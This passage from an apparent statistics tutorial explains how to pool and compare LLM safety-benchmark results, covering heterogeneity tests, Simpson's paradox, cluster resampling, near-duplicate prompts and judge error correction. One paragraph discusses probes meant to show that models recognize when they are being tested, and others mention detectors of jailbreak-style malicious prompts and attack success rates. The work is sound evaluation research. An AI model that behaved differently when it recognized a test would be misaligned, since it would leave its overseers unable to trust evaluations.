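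Weighting by expected use is the most relevant for a claim about deployment, but it requires evidence about real requests, and the interval above does not include the uncertainty in the guessed shares. Equal weights are easy to defend when nobody knows the shares, but they give small sources as much influence as large ones, which is why the second interval is the widest. Weighting by number of prompts is the hardest to justify if the numbers merely reflect the size of the files researchers downloaded.

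Researchers should choose their weights before seeing the results. Zhu and Wang (2026) do this in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*. Their protocol for a study of eight languages and three models commits them to reporting each model and language first, then an equally weighted average.

Changing the benchmark weights can affect rankings more than score differences. *BenchScope* (2026) recalculated a six-benchmark leaderboard using thousands of random sets of weights. When the weights varied moderately, the top model changed 19% of the time. Dropping one benchmark that largely duplicated another moved the leader to fourth place, even though the overall ranking hardly changed.

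### Testing whether the sources differ

The estimates for X, Y and Z would differ somewhat even if B had the same effect on all three populations of prompts. Heterogeneity means real differences beyond this. The usual test is Cochran's Q, which measures how far the source estimates lie from a common average, relative to their standard errors:

*Q* = Σ (*dₖ* − *d̄*)²/SE*ₖ*².

Here *d̄* is an average that weights each source by 1/SE*ₖ*², so that precise estimates count for more. If all the true effects are equal, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are sources.

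In the invented study, the standard errors are 2.2 points for X, 6.8 for Y and 6.6 for Z, and *d̄* is +4.5. *Q* is about 15.4 on two degrees of freedom, and Y contributes 14.1 of that. If the three effects were equal, a *Q* at least this large would occur in about four of every 10,000 studies, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between Y and the other two.

The chi-squared approximation is unreliable when a source has few prompts on which the conditions differ. A permutation test avoids the approximation. The researcher shuffles the source labels among the 300 prompts many times, recomputes *Q* after each shuffle, and counts how often *Q* is at least 15.4.

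A nonsignificant *Q* is weak evidence that the sources agree, especially when the sources are small. The difference between the effects in X and Z has a standard error of 7.0 points. If the true effects were ten points apart, a test at the 5% level would miss the difference about 70% of the time. In very large data sets, even trivial differences become significant. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) reports a *Q* of 518,042 for accuracy across 20 studies, which reflects the amount of data as well as the spread between studies.

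Researchers often add *I*², which is (*Q* − degrees of freedom)/*Q*, or zero if that is negative. It estimates the share of the variation between source estimates that chance does not explain, and it is 87% in the invented study. *I*² can be high even when the effect has the same direction in every source. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026), a study of impaired speech, found *I*² values of 87% to 92% across eight collections of recordings, yet the correlation of interest was negative in all eight. Readers therefore need the source estimates to tell whether an effect varies in size or is confined to a single source.

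### When pooling can reverse a result

A well-known puzzle called Simpson's paradox raises a more drastic worry. A condition can have a higher rate than another in every group and a lower rate when the groups are combined. This cannot happen to a difference in rates if both conditions were scored on the same prompts. The pooled difference is the sum of all the per-prompt differences divided by *n*. Source *k* contributes *nₖdₖ* to that sum, so

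*d* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *dₖ*.

Because the shares *nₖ*/*n* are positive and add up to one, the pooled difference lies between the smallest and largest source differences. If B is higher in every source, it is also higher in the pool.

Missing responses can break this guarantee. Suppose another study runs 100 prompts from each of two sources under both conditions, but 60 of the responses to the second source's prompts under B are missing because the model ran out of space before answering.

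| Source | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10/100 (10%) | 12/100 (12%) |
| Second | 50/100 (50%) | 22/40 (55%) |
| Pooled | 60/200 (30%) | 34/140 (24.3%) |

B has the higher rate in both sources and the lower rate overall. The second source elicits the behaviour far more often, and it makes up half of the responses under A but only 29% of those under B. Write *aₖ* and *bₖ* for the two rates in source *k*, and *uₖ* and *vₖ* for the source's shares of the responses under A and B. The pooled difference then splits into two parts:

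Σ *vₖ*(*bₖ* − *aₖ*) + Σ (*vₖ* − *uₖ*)*aₖ*.

The first sum, which compares the conditions within sources, is +2.9 points. The second, which reflects only the change in the mix, is −8.6 points, for a total of −5.7 points.

Giving both conditions the original 50–50 weights removes the second sum and yields a difference of +3.5 points. This estimate assumes that the 60 missing responses would have resembled the 40 observed ones. B's overall rate would be 17% if none of the missing responses had shown the behaviour and 47% if all of them had, so the data alone do not determine which condition is worse.

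Counting missing answers as safe can reverse the ranking of two models. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model that often failed to produce a final answer. Among recorded answers, its unsafe rate was 18.3% on AILuminate and 14.5% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 15.5% and 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small model. But VibeThinker had recorded answers for only 64% and 82% of the prompts. If the missing answers are counted as safe, its rates fall to 11.7% and 11.9%, below Qwen's on both benchmarks. Latif and colleagues warn against interpreting such a change as safer behaviour.

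Even with complete data, effects in opposite directions can cancel. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias worsens others. The aggregate analysis showed no such side effect, but when the researchers analysed ambiguous contexts separately, they found significant deterioration for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, although an effect can disappear in an average even when the mix of contexts stays the same.

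The proof above also covers only averages over prompts, not correlations. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of African-language text, one pooled correlation fell from +0.296 to +0.061 after the researchers controlled for language, and another changed from +0.050 to −0.027. Pooled correlations partly reflect differences between the languages' averages, which don't exist within a single language.

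AUROC, a common score for detectors, has a similar weakness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. In a pooled data set, many of these pairs combine a positive case from one source with a negative case from another, which no analysis of a single source includes. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example with three groups. A detector gives negative and positive cases scores of 4 and 5 in the first group, 8 and 9 in the second, and 12 and 13 in the third. Its AUROC is 1 in every group. When the groups are pooled in equal proportions, its AUROC drops to 0.67, because positive cases in the lower-scoring groups rank below negative cases in the higher-scoring ones. A second detector, with an AUROC of 0.71 in every group,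 scores lower than the first in each group but higher on the pooled data.

Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 measures of a language model's uncertainty on saved outputs from four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs of measures, one measure did better on every task but worse under some mix of the four. They don't claim that these mixes are realistic. When they adjusted each measure to have the same distribution of scores on every task, all the reversals disappeared. So a measure with a higher AUROC on every source benchmark doesn't necessarily have a higher AUROC on the pooled data.

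### OLMo 3 on two benchmarks

The heterogeneity test can be applied to published results such as Latif and colleagues' comparison of two versions of OLMo 3, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Think's unsafe rate was 3.67 points higher than Instruct's on SORRY-Bench (interval +1.15 to +6.19, 436 prompts) and 5.58 points higher on AILuminate (+3.67 to +7.50, 1,200 prompts).

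Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.29 and 0.98 points. The two benchmarks use separate prompts, so the standard error of the difference between the effects is √(1.29² + 0.98²) = 1.61. The difference is 1.91 points, with an interval of −1.3 to +5.1 and a *p*-value of 0.24. For two sources, Cochran's *Q* is (1.91/1.61)² = 1.4 on one degree of freedom.

The data are therefore compatible with an equal effect on both benchmarks, but also with an effect five points larger on AILuminate. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.5 points. The choice of weights makes little difference here. The overall effect is +5.1 when weighted by prompts, 73% of which come from AILuminate, and +4.6 when the two benchmarks are weighted equally.

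The increase on SORRY-Bench has *p* = 0.0090 and the one on AILuminate has *p* below 0.001, so only AILuminate passes the corrected threshold of 0.0083 that Latif and colleagues mention for their six comparisons. The test of the difference does not support concluding from this that extra reasoning is harmful on AILuminate but not on SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench also has little more than a third as many prompts, so an equally large effect would be harder to detect there.

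Estimates with opposite signs can mislead in the same way. When Latif and colleagues retrained VibeThinker-3B for safety with a method called GRPO, its unsafe rate changed by −1.3 points on AILuminate (−3.5 to +0.8) and by +0.9 on SORRY-Bench (−1.9 to +3.9). The 2.2-point difference between these changes has a standard error of about 1.8 and a *p*-value of 0.23. Chance could easily produce it, so these results are not good evidence that the method helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other.

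Base rates complicate the comparison further. On SORRY-Bench, OLMo's unsafe rate rises from 3.9% for Instruct to 7.6% for Think, and on AILuminate from 9.8% to 15.3%. AILuminate has the larger increase in points, but SORRY-Bench has the larger ratio, 1.9 compared with 1.6. The same pattern appears at both earlier stages of training for which Latif and colleagues report results. If Think's unsafe rate were 1.7 times Instruct's on every benchmark, the increase would be 2.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 6.9 on AILuminate, and a large enough study would find that the benchmarks differed in points even though their ratios were the same.

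Percentage points are usually more useful for judging harm, because they show how many more responses are unsafe. A claim that a model is "equally affected" on two benchmarks is ambiguous unless the scale is stated. Publishing both rates for each source lets readers calculate the change on either scale. In the invented study, Y and Z both start at 20%, so base rates can't explain why they differ.

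Agreement between the benchmarks does not show that reasoning causes the increase either. Latif and colleagues point out that the Think and Instruct versions also differ in their training data and objectives. These differences would affect the results on any benchmark.

### What a benchmark's name stands for

Even after the test has shown that Y differs from X and Z, the cause can be hard to identify because benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared the contents of five safety benchmarks, including AILuminate, in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. They converted each prompt into a numerical representation of its meaning and grouped similar prompts into six clusters, which a language model then labelled by type of harm.

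The benchmarks were spread unevenly over the clusters. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated in privacy and WildGuardMix's in self-harm. These two benchmarks also had much longer prompts, with medians of over 700 characters, compared with between 55 and 136 for Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate. If a model behaved differently on WildGuardMix and AILuminate, the cause could be the topic, the length or something else.

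The clusters are only moderately distinct, and Bennion and colleagues describe limits in their study, including an unusually lenient 85% confidence level for choosing the sample size and equal weights for all five benchmarks. But the gap in prompt length doesn't depend on the clustering, and it is large enough to matter in any comparison between benchmarks with short prompts and those with long ones.

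A researcher can separate such explanations by comparing prompts that share a topic and length but come from different sources. If all the long prompts come from Y, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of length from the effect of Y. The study then needs new prompts, such as shortened versions of Y's prompts or lengthened versions of X's.

Earlier researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. They took the probes' success as evidence that models recognize when someone is testing them. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on the same contrast, with prompt lengths matched, and then had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Rewriting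 requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe had mainly learned the format.

When Devbunova added conversational test prompts and rewritten user requests to the training data, so that format no longer revealed the answer, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) interprets this as recovery of a genuine signal about context. That may be right, but the improved probe could still be detecting whether a prompt came from the ShareGPT collection, since all of the user requests did and none of the test prompts did. The experiment also used only one eight-billion-parameter model.

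### Published results that a breakdown overturned

A classifier can score almost perfectly by recognizing which data set a prompt came from. Several papers report AUROCs above 0.99 for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) reproduced this with 18 data sets and a probe on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts. Fomin then trained the classifier on all the data sets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set. The AUROC fell to 0.912.

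This use of leave-one-source-out is a stricter test than recomputing an average, because it tests the classifier on a source it has never seen. The earlier scores were so high partly because most of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could usually label a prompt correctly by detecting its source. A separate classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time.

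The drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may exaggerate the problem, because a differently trained classifier scores each left-out data set and the pooled scores may not be on the same scale. Fomin argues that the average also hides larger failures, because some sources are so easy that the classifier does well on them whether or not it was trained on them. For six data sets with their own test sets, he compared accuracy with and without training on the same source, and the gap ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Each comparison stays within one data set, which avoids the problem of scale, and the results show that near-perfect detection does not carry over to some unseen sources.

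In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a similar weakness in methods that detect hallucinations, or confident false statements, from a model's internal activity. They tested 22 methods on six data sets. Four of the data sets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of the answers' wording, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. In the other two data sets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the model wrote its own answers. On HaluBench, two methods trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

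An average over the six data sets would have hidden all of this. The breakdown is strong evidence that high scores on the first four do not demonstrate hallucination detection. It is much weaker evidence of how well the two best methods work, because one of them is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own and both succeeded on only one of the two data sets with freely written answers.

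## Extending the claim to benchmarks that were not tested

An average effect over benchmarks X, Y and Z can support two claims. The narrower claim is about the prompts that these three benchmarks represent, so a repeat of the study would use the same benchmarks with fresh prompts from each. The broader claim is about benchmarks of this kind in general. It treats the three as a sample, so a repeat might use three others. Abstracts usually make the broader claim, but all the intervals so far for the invented study support only the narrower one.

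With equal weights, the estimate is +11.5 points for both claims, but the standard errors differ. Suppose the *G* sources in a study are a random draw from *T* suitable benchmarks. The variance of their average effect is approximately

(1 − *G*/*T*) × τ²/*G* + (average of SE*ₖ*²)/*G*,

where τ² is the variance of the true effects across benchmarks and SE*ₖ* is the standard error within source *k*. The first term is the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, and the second is the uncertainty from the choice of prompts within them.

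In the invented study, the three source estimates have a variance of 257 squared points. Sampling of prompts accounts for about 32 of this, which leaves a τ² of about 225, or a standard deviation of 15 points between benchmarks. If X, Y and Z are the only benchmarks of interest, *T* is 3, the first term is zero and the standard error is 3.2 points. The standard error is 6.9 points if they came from a set of six, and 9.3 points if they came from a very large set.

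More prompts reduce only the second term, so even unlimited prompts from X, Y and Z would lower the standard error for the broader claim only from 9.3 to 8.7 points.

### Resampling three benchmarks

Cluster resampling adapts the bootstrap to the broader claim by redrawing whole benchmarks, each with all its prompts. Each resample here is three draws with replacement from X, Y and Z. One resample might be X, X and Y, with an equally weighted average of +11.3 points. Redrawing the prompts within each benchmark as well would count their variation twice, as redrawing the responses within each redrawn prompt does.

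This procedure gives a 95% percentile interval of +2 to +30 points. The interval excludes zero, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because three sources allow only ten distinct resamples, however many are drawn. The resample that contains X three times has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, and so does the one that contains Y three times. Both probabilities exceed 2.5%, so the interval runs from the smallest source effect to the largest.

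With three sources, the interval must therefore exclude zero whenever all the effects have the same sign. If there were no overall effect, and each source were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, all three would agree 25% of the time, so the method would give a false alarm in 25% of studies instead of the intended 5%.

A *t* interval on the three effects is much wider, from about −28 to +51 points. The effects have a standard deviation of 16.0 points, so the standard error of their average is 16.0/√3, or 9.3. The *t* interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96, because three observations give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The bootstrap does not correct for this, and its standard error is only 7.6 points because it has the same small-group bias as stratified resampling.

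The *t* interval assumes that effects across benchmarks follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. Three benchmarks with such different results give little information about the average effect over others, so the interval doesn't show that B has no effect. Ten benchmarks with the same average and spread would be barely enough to exclude zero. The effect on one new benchmark is even harder to predict, with a 95% prediction interval of −68 to +91 points.

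### Resampling six benchmarks

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how small changes to a prompt affect accuracy. They resampled whole benchmarks 10,000 times from their six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging word-level change lowered average accuracy by 6.49 points, with an interval of 4.22 to 10.12.

Resampling works better with six benchmarks than with three. There are 462 distinct resamples, and if there were no overall effect, all six benchmarks would agree in sign only about 3% of the time. But the intervals are still likely to be too narrow. For a plain average of six normally distributed effects, the bootstrap interval has about 87% coverage, and a *t* interval would be over 40% wider.

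The statistic in *Brittlebench* is also harder to bootstrap than a plain average, because it is the drop under the worst of a group of similar changes, and the worst change can differ between resamples. GPT-5's drop from extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks was 0.77 points, with an interval of 0.00 to 10.91. One estimate, −0.01 for Llama 3.1 70B under paraphrasing, lies just outside its own interval of 0.00 to 0.98. The largest of several noisy drops tends to be positive even if none of the changes does harm, so an interval above zero is weaker evidence of harm than usual.

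Romanou and colleagues describe their intervals only as the variation across resamples of their set of benchmarks. All six benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they are poor evidence about other formats. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the six, word-level changes lowered Qwen-32B's score by 36 points, compared with 7.5 for the worst such change on the six.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a Python package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based loosely on simulations. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Both thresholds refer to items within an evaluation, but when a researcher resamples benchmarks, each benchmark counts as one item, and few behavioural studies use as many as 15. A rule against computing any interval seems too strict for six benchmarks, because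 a *t* interval can still be informative if the effects are similar.

### How grouping inflates the variance

The same problem arises within a single benchmark when several prompts share a template, a text passage or a code repository. As with repeated responses, the loss of precision depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, here the share of the variance that lies between groups of prompts. For groups of *m* prompts each, the variance of an average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

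1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally precise. As the groups grow, this number approaches *G*/ρ, so even a small ρ matters when there are few groups. For the paired differences in the invented study, ρ across sources is about 0.11. Three sources with 100 prompts each would have a design effect of about 12, so the 300 prompts would be as precise as about 25 independent ones. Unlimited prompts from the same three sources would raise this number only to about 27.

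Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which doesn't require equal groups or a separate estimate of ρ. If *dᵢ꜀* is the paired difference for prompt *i* in group *c*, and *d̄* is the overall average, then

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ*꜀* (Σ*ᵢ* (*dᵢ꜀* − *d̄*))²).

The inner sum adds up the deviations from the average within one group. If they mostly have the same sign, the total is large and so is its square. If they are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

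The correction can be large. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

In the invented study, treating each source as one group gives group totals of −11.3, +13.4 and −2.1. The clustered standard error of the pooled +7.7 points is therefore 5.9 points, compared with 2.3 from the ordinary formula. Even 5.9 is probably too small, because the three totals must add up to zero, so only two are free to vary, and the formula is reliable only with many groups.

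### A test on templates and repositories

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly these methods fail when sources are few. In one experiment, Qiu collected 64 answers per problem from a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu then repeatedly drew evaluations of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed while varying the number of templates from 100 to ten. The score was pass@1, the average share of attempts that solved the problem.

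| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the score varied more than three times as much as with 100, but the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so it contained the true value only about half the time. Resampling whole templates worked much better, although coverage still fell to 85%.

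The second experiment used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The median ρ across repositories was 0.034, far below the 0.74 that Qiu estimated for templates. Each simulated evaluation had 40 tasks. The repository bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one, where the interval has no width.

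Ignoring the repositories gave 83% coverage in that last case. With very few groups and a small ρ, the cluster bootstrap can therefore give much worse coverage than the method it is meant to correct.

### Using earlier results

A handful of sources is too few to estimate the variation between sources well, so Qiu estimated it from other data. The correction multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), with ρ estimated from 15 other mathematics questions or from ten other systems' results on SWE-bench. With ten templates, it raised the ordinary standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

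The same information can help researchers plan a study, where the factor (1 − *G*/*T*) matters. The simple design effect predicted that the standard deviation with ten templates would be 2.77 times that with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The 100-template evaluations used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores more stable than the simple formula assumes. Including the factor raised the prediction to 3.49. On SWE-bench, omitting the factor made the predictions 25% to 35% too high.

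The GSM-Symbolic pilot needed 2,560 model responses, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so the repair makes sense only if researchers reuse the estimate or already have earlier results. On SWE-bench, where such results are public, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems, so a value estimated from other systems suits a typical system and may be wrong for an unusual one.

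The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that either the pilot was too small to estimate ρ for this score, since its estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, or the simple formula omits something important. Safety researchers sometimes report whether a model gives at least one harmful answer in many attempts. That measure has the same form, so the correction would need separate validation for it.

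Qiu first separated pilot templates from test templates, but many templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original question. This made the pass@16 result look slightly better. When Qiu separated the data by original question instead, pass@16 coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%, though the smaller number of distinct questions in the new pilot may explain part of the drop. Coverage for pass@1 barely changed.

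A further experiment shows that the formula can fit well even when groups differ for reasons other than shared sources. MATH-500 has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty, then drew 12 of the 35 groups at a time. The design effect predicted a 3.14-fold increase in the standard deviation, close to the measured 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the groups differed because some contained harder problems. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. A good fit shows that the grouping explains variance, but researchers need to hold topic and difficulty constant before they attribute that variance to shared sources.

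All of Qiu's evidence concerns accuracy on templates and repositories. To apply the repair to the invented study, researchers would need earlier estimates of how much the effect of B, or of a very similar intervention, varies across many behavioural benchmarks. Such estimates will rarely exist for a new intervention.

### Other methods for few sources

The most reliable remedy is to use more benchmarks, even if each supplies fewer prompts. If the invented study had taken 30 prompts from each of ten benchmarks instead of 100 from each of three, the standard error for the broader claim would have been about 5.3 points instead of 9.0. The multiplier for a *t* interval would also have fallen from 4.30 to 2.26. Adding prompts to existing benchmarks helps far less. In Qiu's example with 20 templates, doubling the problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. The new benchmarks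 still have to resemble those the claim is about.

**Small-sample corrections** widen the interval to allow for the small number of groups. In *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, the econometricians MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb describe a standard error based on leaving out each group in turn:

SE = √(((*G* − 1)/*G*) × Σ (*d*₍₋*ₖ*₎ − *d*)²),

where *d*₍₋*ₖ*₎ is the estimate without group *k*. The leave-one-source-out estimates of +19.0, +2.1 and +8.5 give a standard error of 10.3 points, almost twice the 5.9 from the clustered formula. With the multiplier for three groups, the interval around the pooled +7.7 is −37 to +52. These corrections work best when the groups are similar in size and spread. X has five times as many prompts as Z, which is one reason why the two standard errors differ so much.

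The **wild cluster bootstrap** keeps every group in every resample. A simple version tests whether the effect is zero by multiplying all the differences in each group by +1 or −1 at random and checking how often the resulting test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With three sources, there are only eight patterns of signs, and two of them match or exceed the observed result because X, Y and Z all have positive effects. The *p*-value is therefore 0.25, the same 25% that the ordinary cluster bootstrap did not show.

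With random signs and *G* sources, the smallest two-sided *p*-value is 2/2*ᴳ*, so a study needs at least six sources to reach the 5% level, however large the effect. *Cluster-Robust Inference* recommends the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check because it often works when other approximations fail. However, *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs can remain wrong even with unlimited data if the group totals have such extreme values that the usual central limit theorem doesn't apply. A few groups that are vastly larger than the rest can cause this.

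A **hierarchical Bayesian model** treats the true effect in each source as a draw from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates the individual effects, μ and τ together. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to compare two classifiers across many data sets. Analysing the data sets jointly reduced the estimation error, because the model pulls noisy individual results towards the common average. The model also gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent, which a significance test doesn't provide.

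However, three sources provide little information about τ, so the results depend heavily on its prior distribution. Suppose the prior for μ is flat and the prior for τ is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The 95% credible interval for μ in the invented study is about −1 to +22 if that normal distribution has a standard deviation of 5 points, and about −13 to +36 if the standard deviation is 20 points. Both intervals are narrower than the *t* interval because the priors effectively rule out very large values of τ. This is useful if earlier studies justify the prior. Otherwise, a careful report would show the results under several priors.

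### Near-duplicate prompts

Source labels don't capture all the dependence between prompts, because safety benchmarks often contain near-copies of the same request. *Intent Laundering* (2026) used a similarity score to look for duplicates within two such benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the same threshold, 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a matching sample.

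*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, checks its own 200 harmful queries in a similar way, comparing every pair by the share of eight-character sequences they have in common. By this measure 38 queries are redundant, which leaves 162, and the paper concludes that intervals are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor could be too small. The redundant queries are concentrated in a few groups, and an average over all 200 queries counts the largest group 12 times, once for each query in it. If near-duplicates always produced the same outcome, the published group sizes mean that the 200 queries would carry only as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the intervals would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The true factor depends on how similar the outcomes within each group are. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of near-duplicates,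 would estimate it directly and should work well with 162 groups.

Character matching misses prompts that make the same request in different words. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, instead grouped prompts by numerical representations of their meaning. Their Bayesian model treats the number of groups as unknown, assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, and gives each group equal weight. They applied it to two small language models on four sets of attacks with 36 to 64 prompts each. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and the Bayesian model reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%.

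The equal weights change the quantity being estimated. For one model and attack, the ordinary estimate was a 31% success rate, with an interval of 22% to 40%. The hierarchical model gave 26%, with an interval of 24% to 28%. The second interval is narrower, even after a correction for dependence, because it describes only the average over the groups of prompts already in the benchmark. The model doesn't treat those groups as a sample from a larger set, so the interval doesn't extend to new kinds of attack.

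Near-duplicate prompts in different benchmarks are a particular problem because they can make results from apparently independent sources agree. *FUSE* checks for this by comparing its harmful queries with the 298 opening prompts it uses for multi-turn attacks, and finds no pair with a similarity of 0.50 or more. A researcher who finds shared prompts can keep one copy of each, or resample all copies together. If the overlap is extensive, it is safer to count the two benchmarks as one source. In the invented study, merging X and Z would leave only two sources and raise the multiplier for a *t* interval from 4.30 to 12.7.

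## Distortions that neither check can detect

The bootstrap resamples outcomes already in the table, so it changes how often each prompt appears but not the prompt's recorded label. Anything that was the same for all the prompts therefore stays the same in every resample. In the invented study, this includes the judge and its instructions, the phrasing of the prompts, the model's settings, and how the benchmark builders chose what to include. A breakdown by source does not vary them either.

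Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 5% of its responses. The judge catches every real case but also mislabels 10% of the harmless responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it will flag 50 correctly and 95 wrongly, so the study will report a rate of about 14.5%. With 300 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 10.5% to 18.5%. With 30,000 prompts, it runs from 14.1% to 14.9%. More prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If the judge makes the same mistakes on every benchmark, the breakdown will show inflated rates in all of them.

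### Errors in the judge's labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Write *q₁* for the judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, and *q₀* for its specificity, the share of harmless responses it labels correctly. A true rate *θ* then produces an expected judged rate of

*p* = *θq₁* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q₀*).

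When a behaviour is rare, specificity matters most, because there are so many harmless responses to mislabel.

The judge's instructions can change these error rates considerably. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether they asked the judge to check each claim separately or assess the response as a whole, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

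| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

For DeepSeek V3, a study would report an interval of roughly 10% to 17% if it used the most lenient instructions, and roughly 33% to 42% if it used the strictest. A reader could not tell from either interval that other instructions would give such a different result. Most of the variation came from surface wording. The gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points over all 12 versions, and the largest gap among three rewordings of the same instructions averaged 10.8.

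These gaps compare the extremes of 12 versions, so two versions picked at random would usually differ by less. Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment shows that different instructions give different results, but not which instructions are right. An easy extra check is to run the judge again with several wordings of its instructions and report the range.

To find the true rate, people have to label some of the responses. Their labels give estimates of *q₁* and *q₀*, and Lee and colleagues invert the formula to get

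*θ* = (*p* + *q₀* − 1)/(*q₀* + *q₁* − 1).

In the example, this corrects 14.5% to 5%. But the correction is also uncertain. If the specificity of 90% came from 100 human-labelled harmless responses, the interval would extend about six points either side of 5%, even with unlimited prompts. Narrowing that to two points either side would take nearly 1,000 such responses.

A bootstrap can include uncertainty about a judge's error rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 97%. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples the 82 papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and uses them to correct for GPT-5.4's errors. The method assumes that both rates are the same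 across all 65,704 pairs.

### When an error cancels in a difference

Defenders of the two checks can reply that most behavioural claims concern differences, and that a constant error may partly cancel when the same judge labels both conditions. If sensitivity and specificity are the same under A and B, the formula gives

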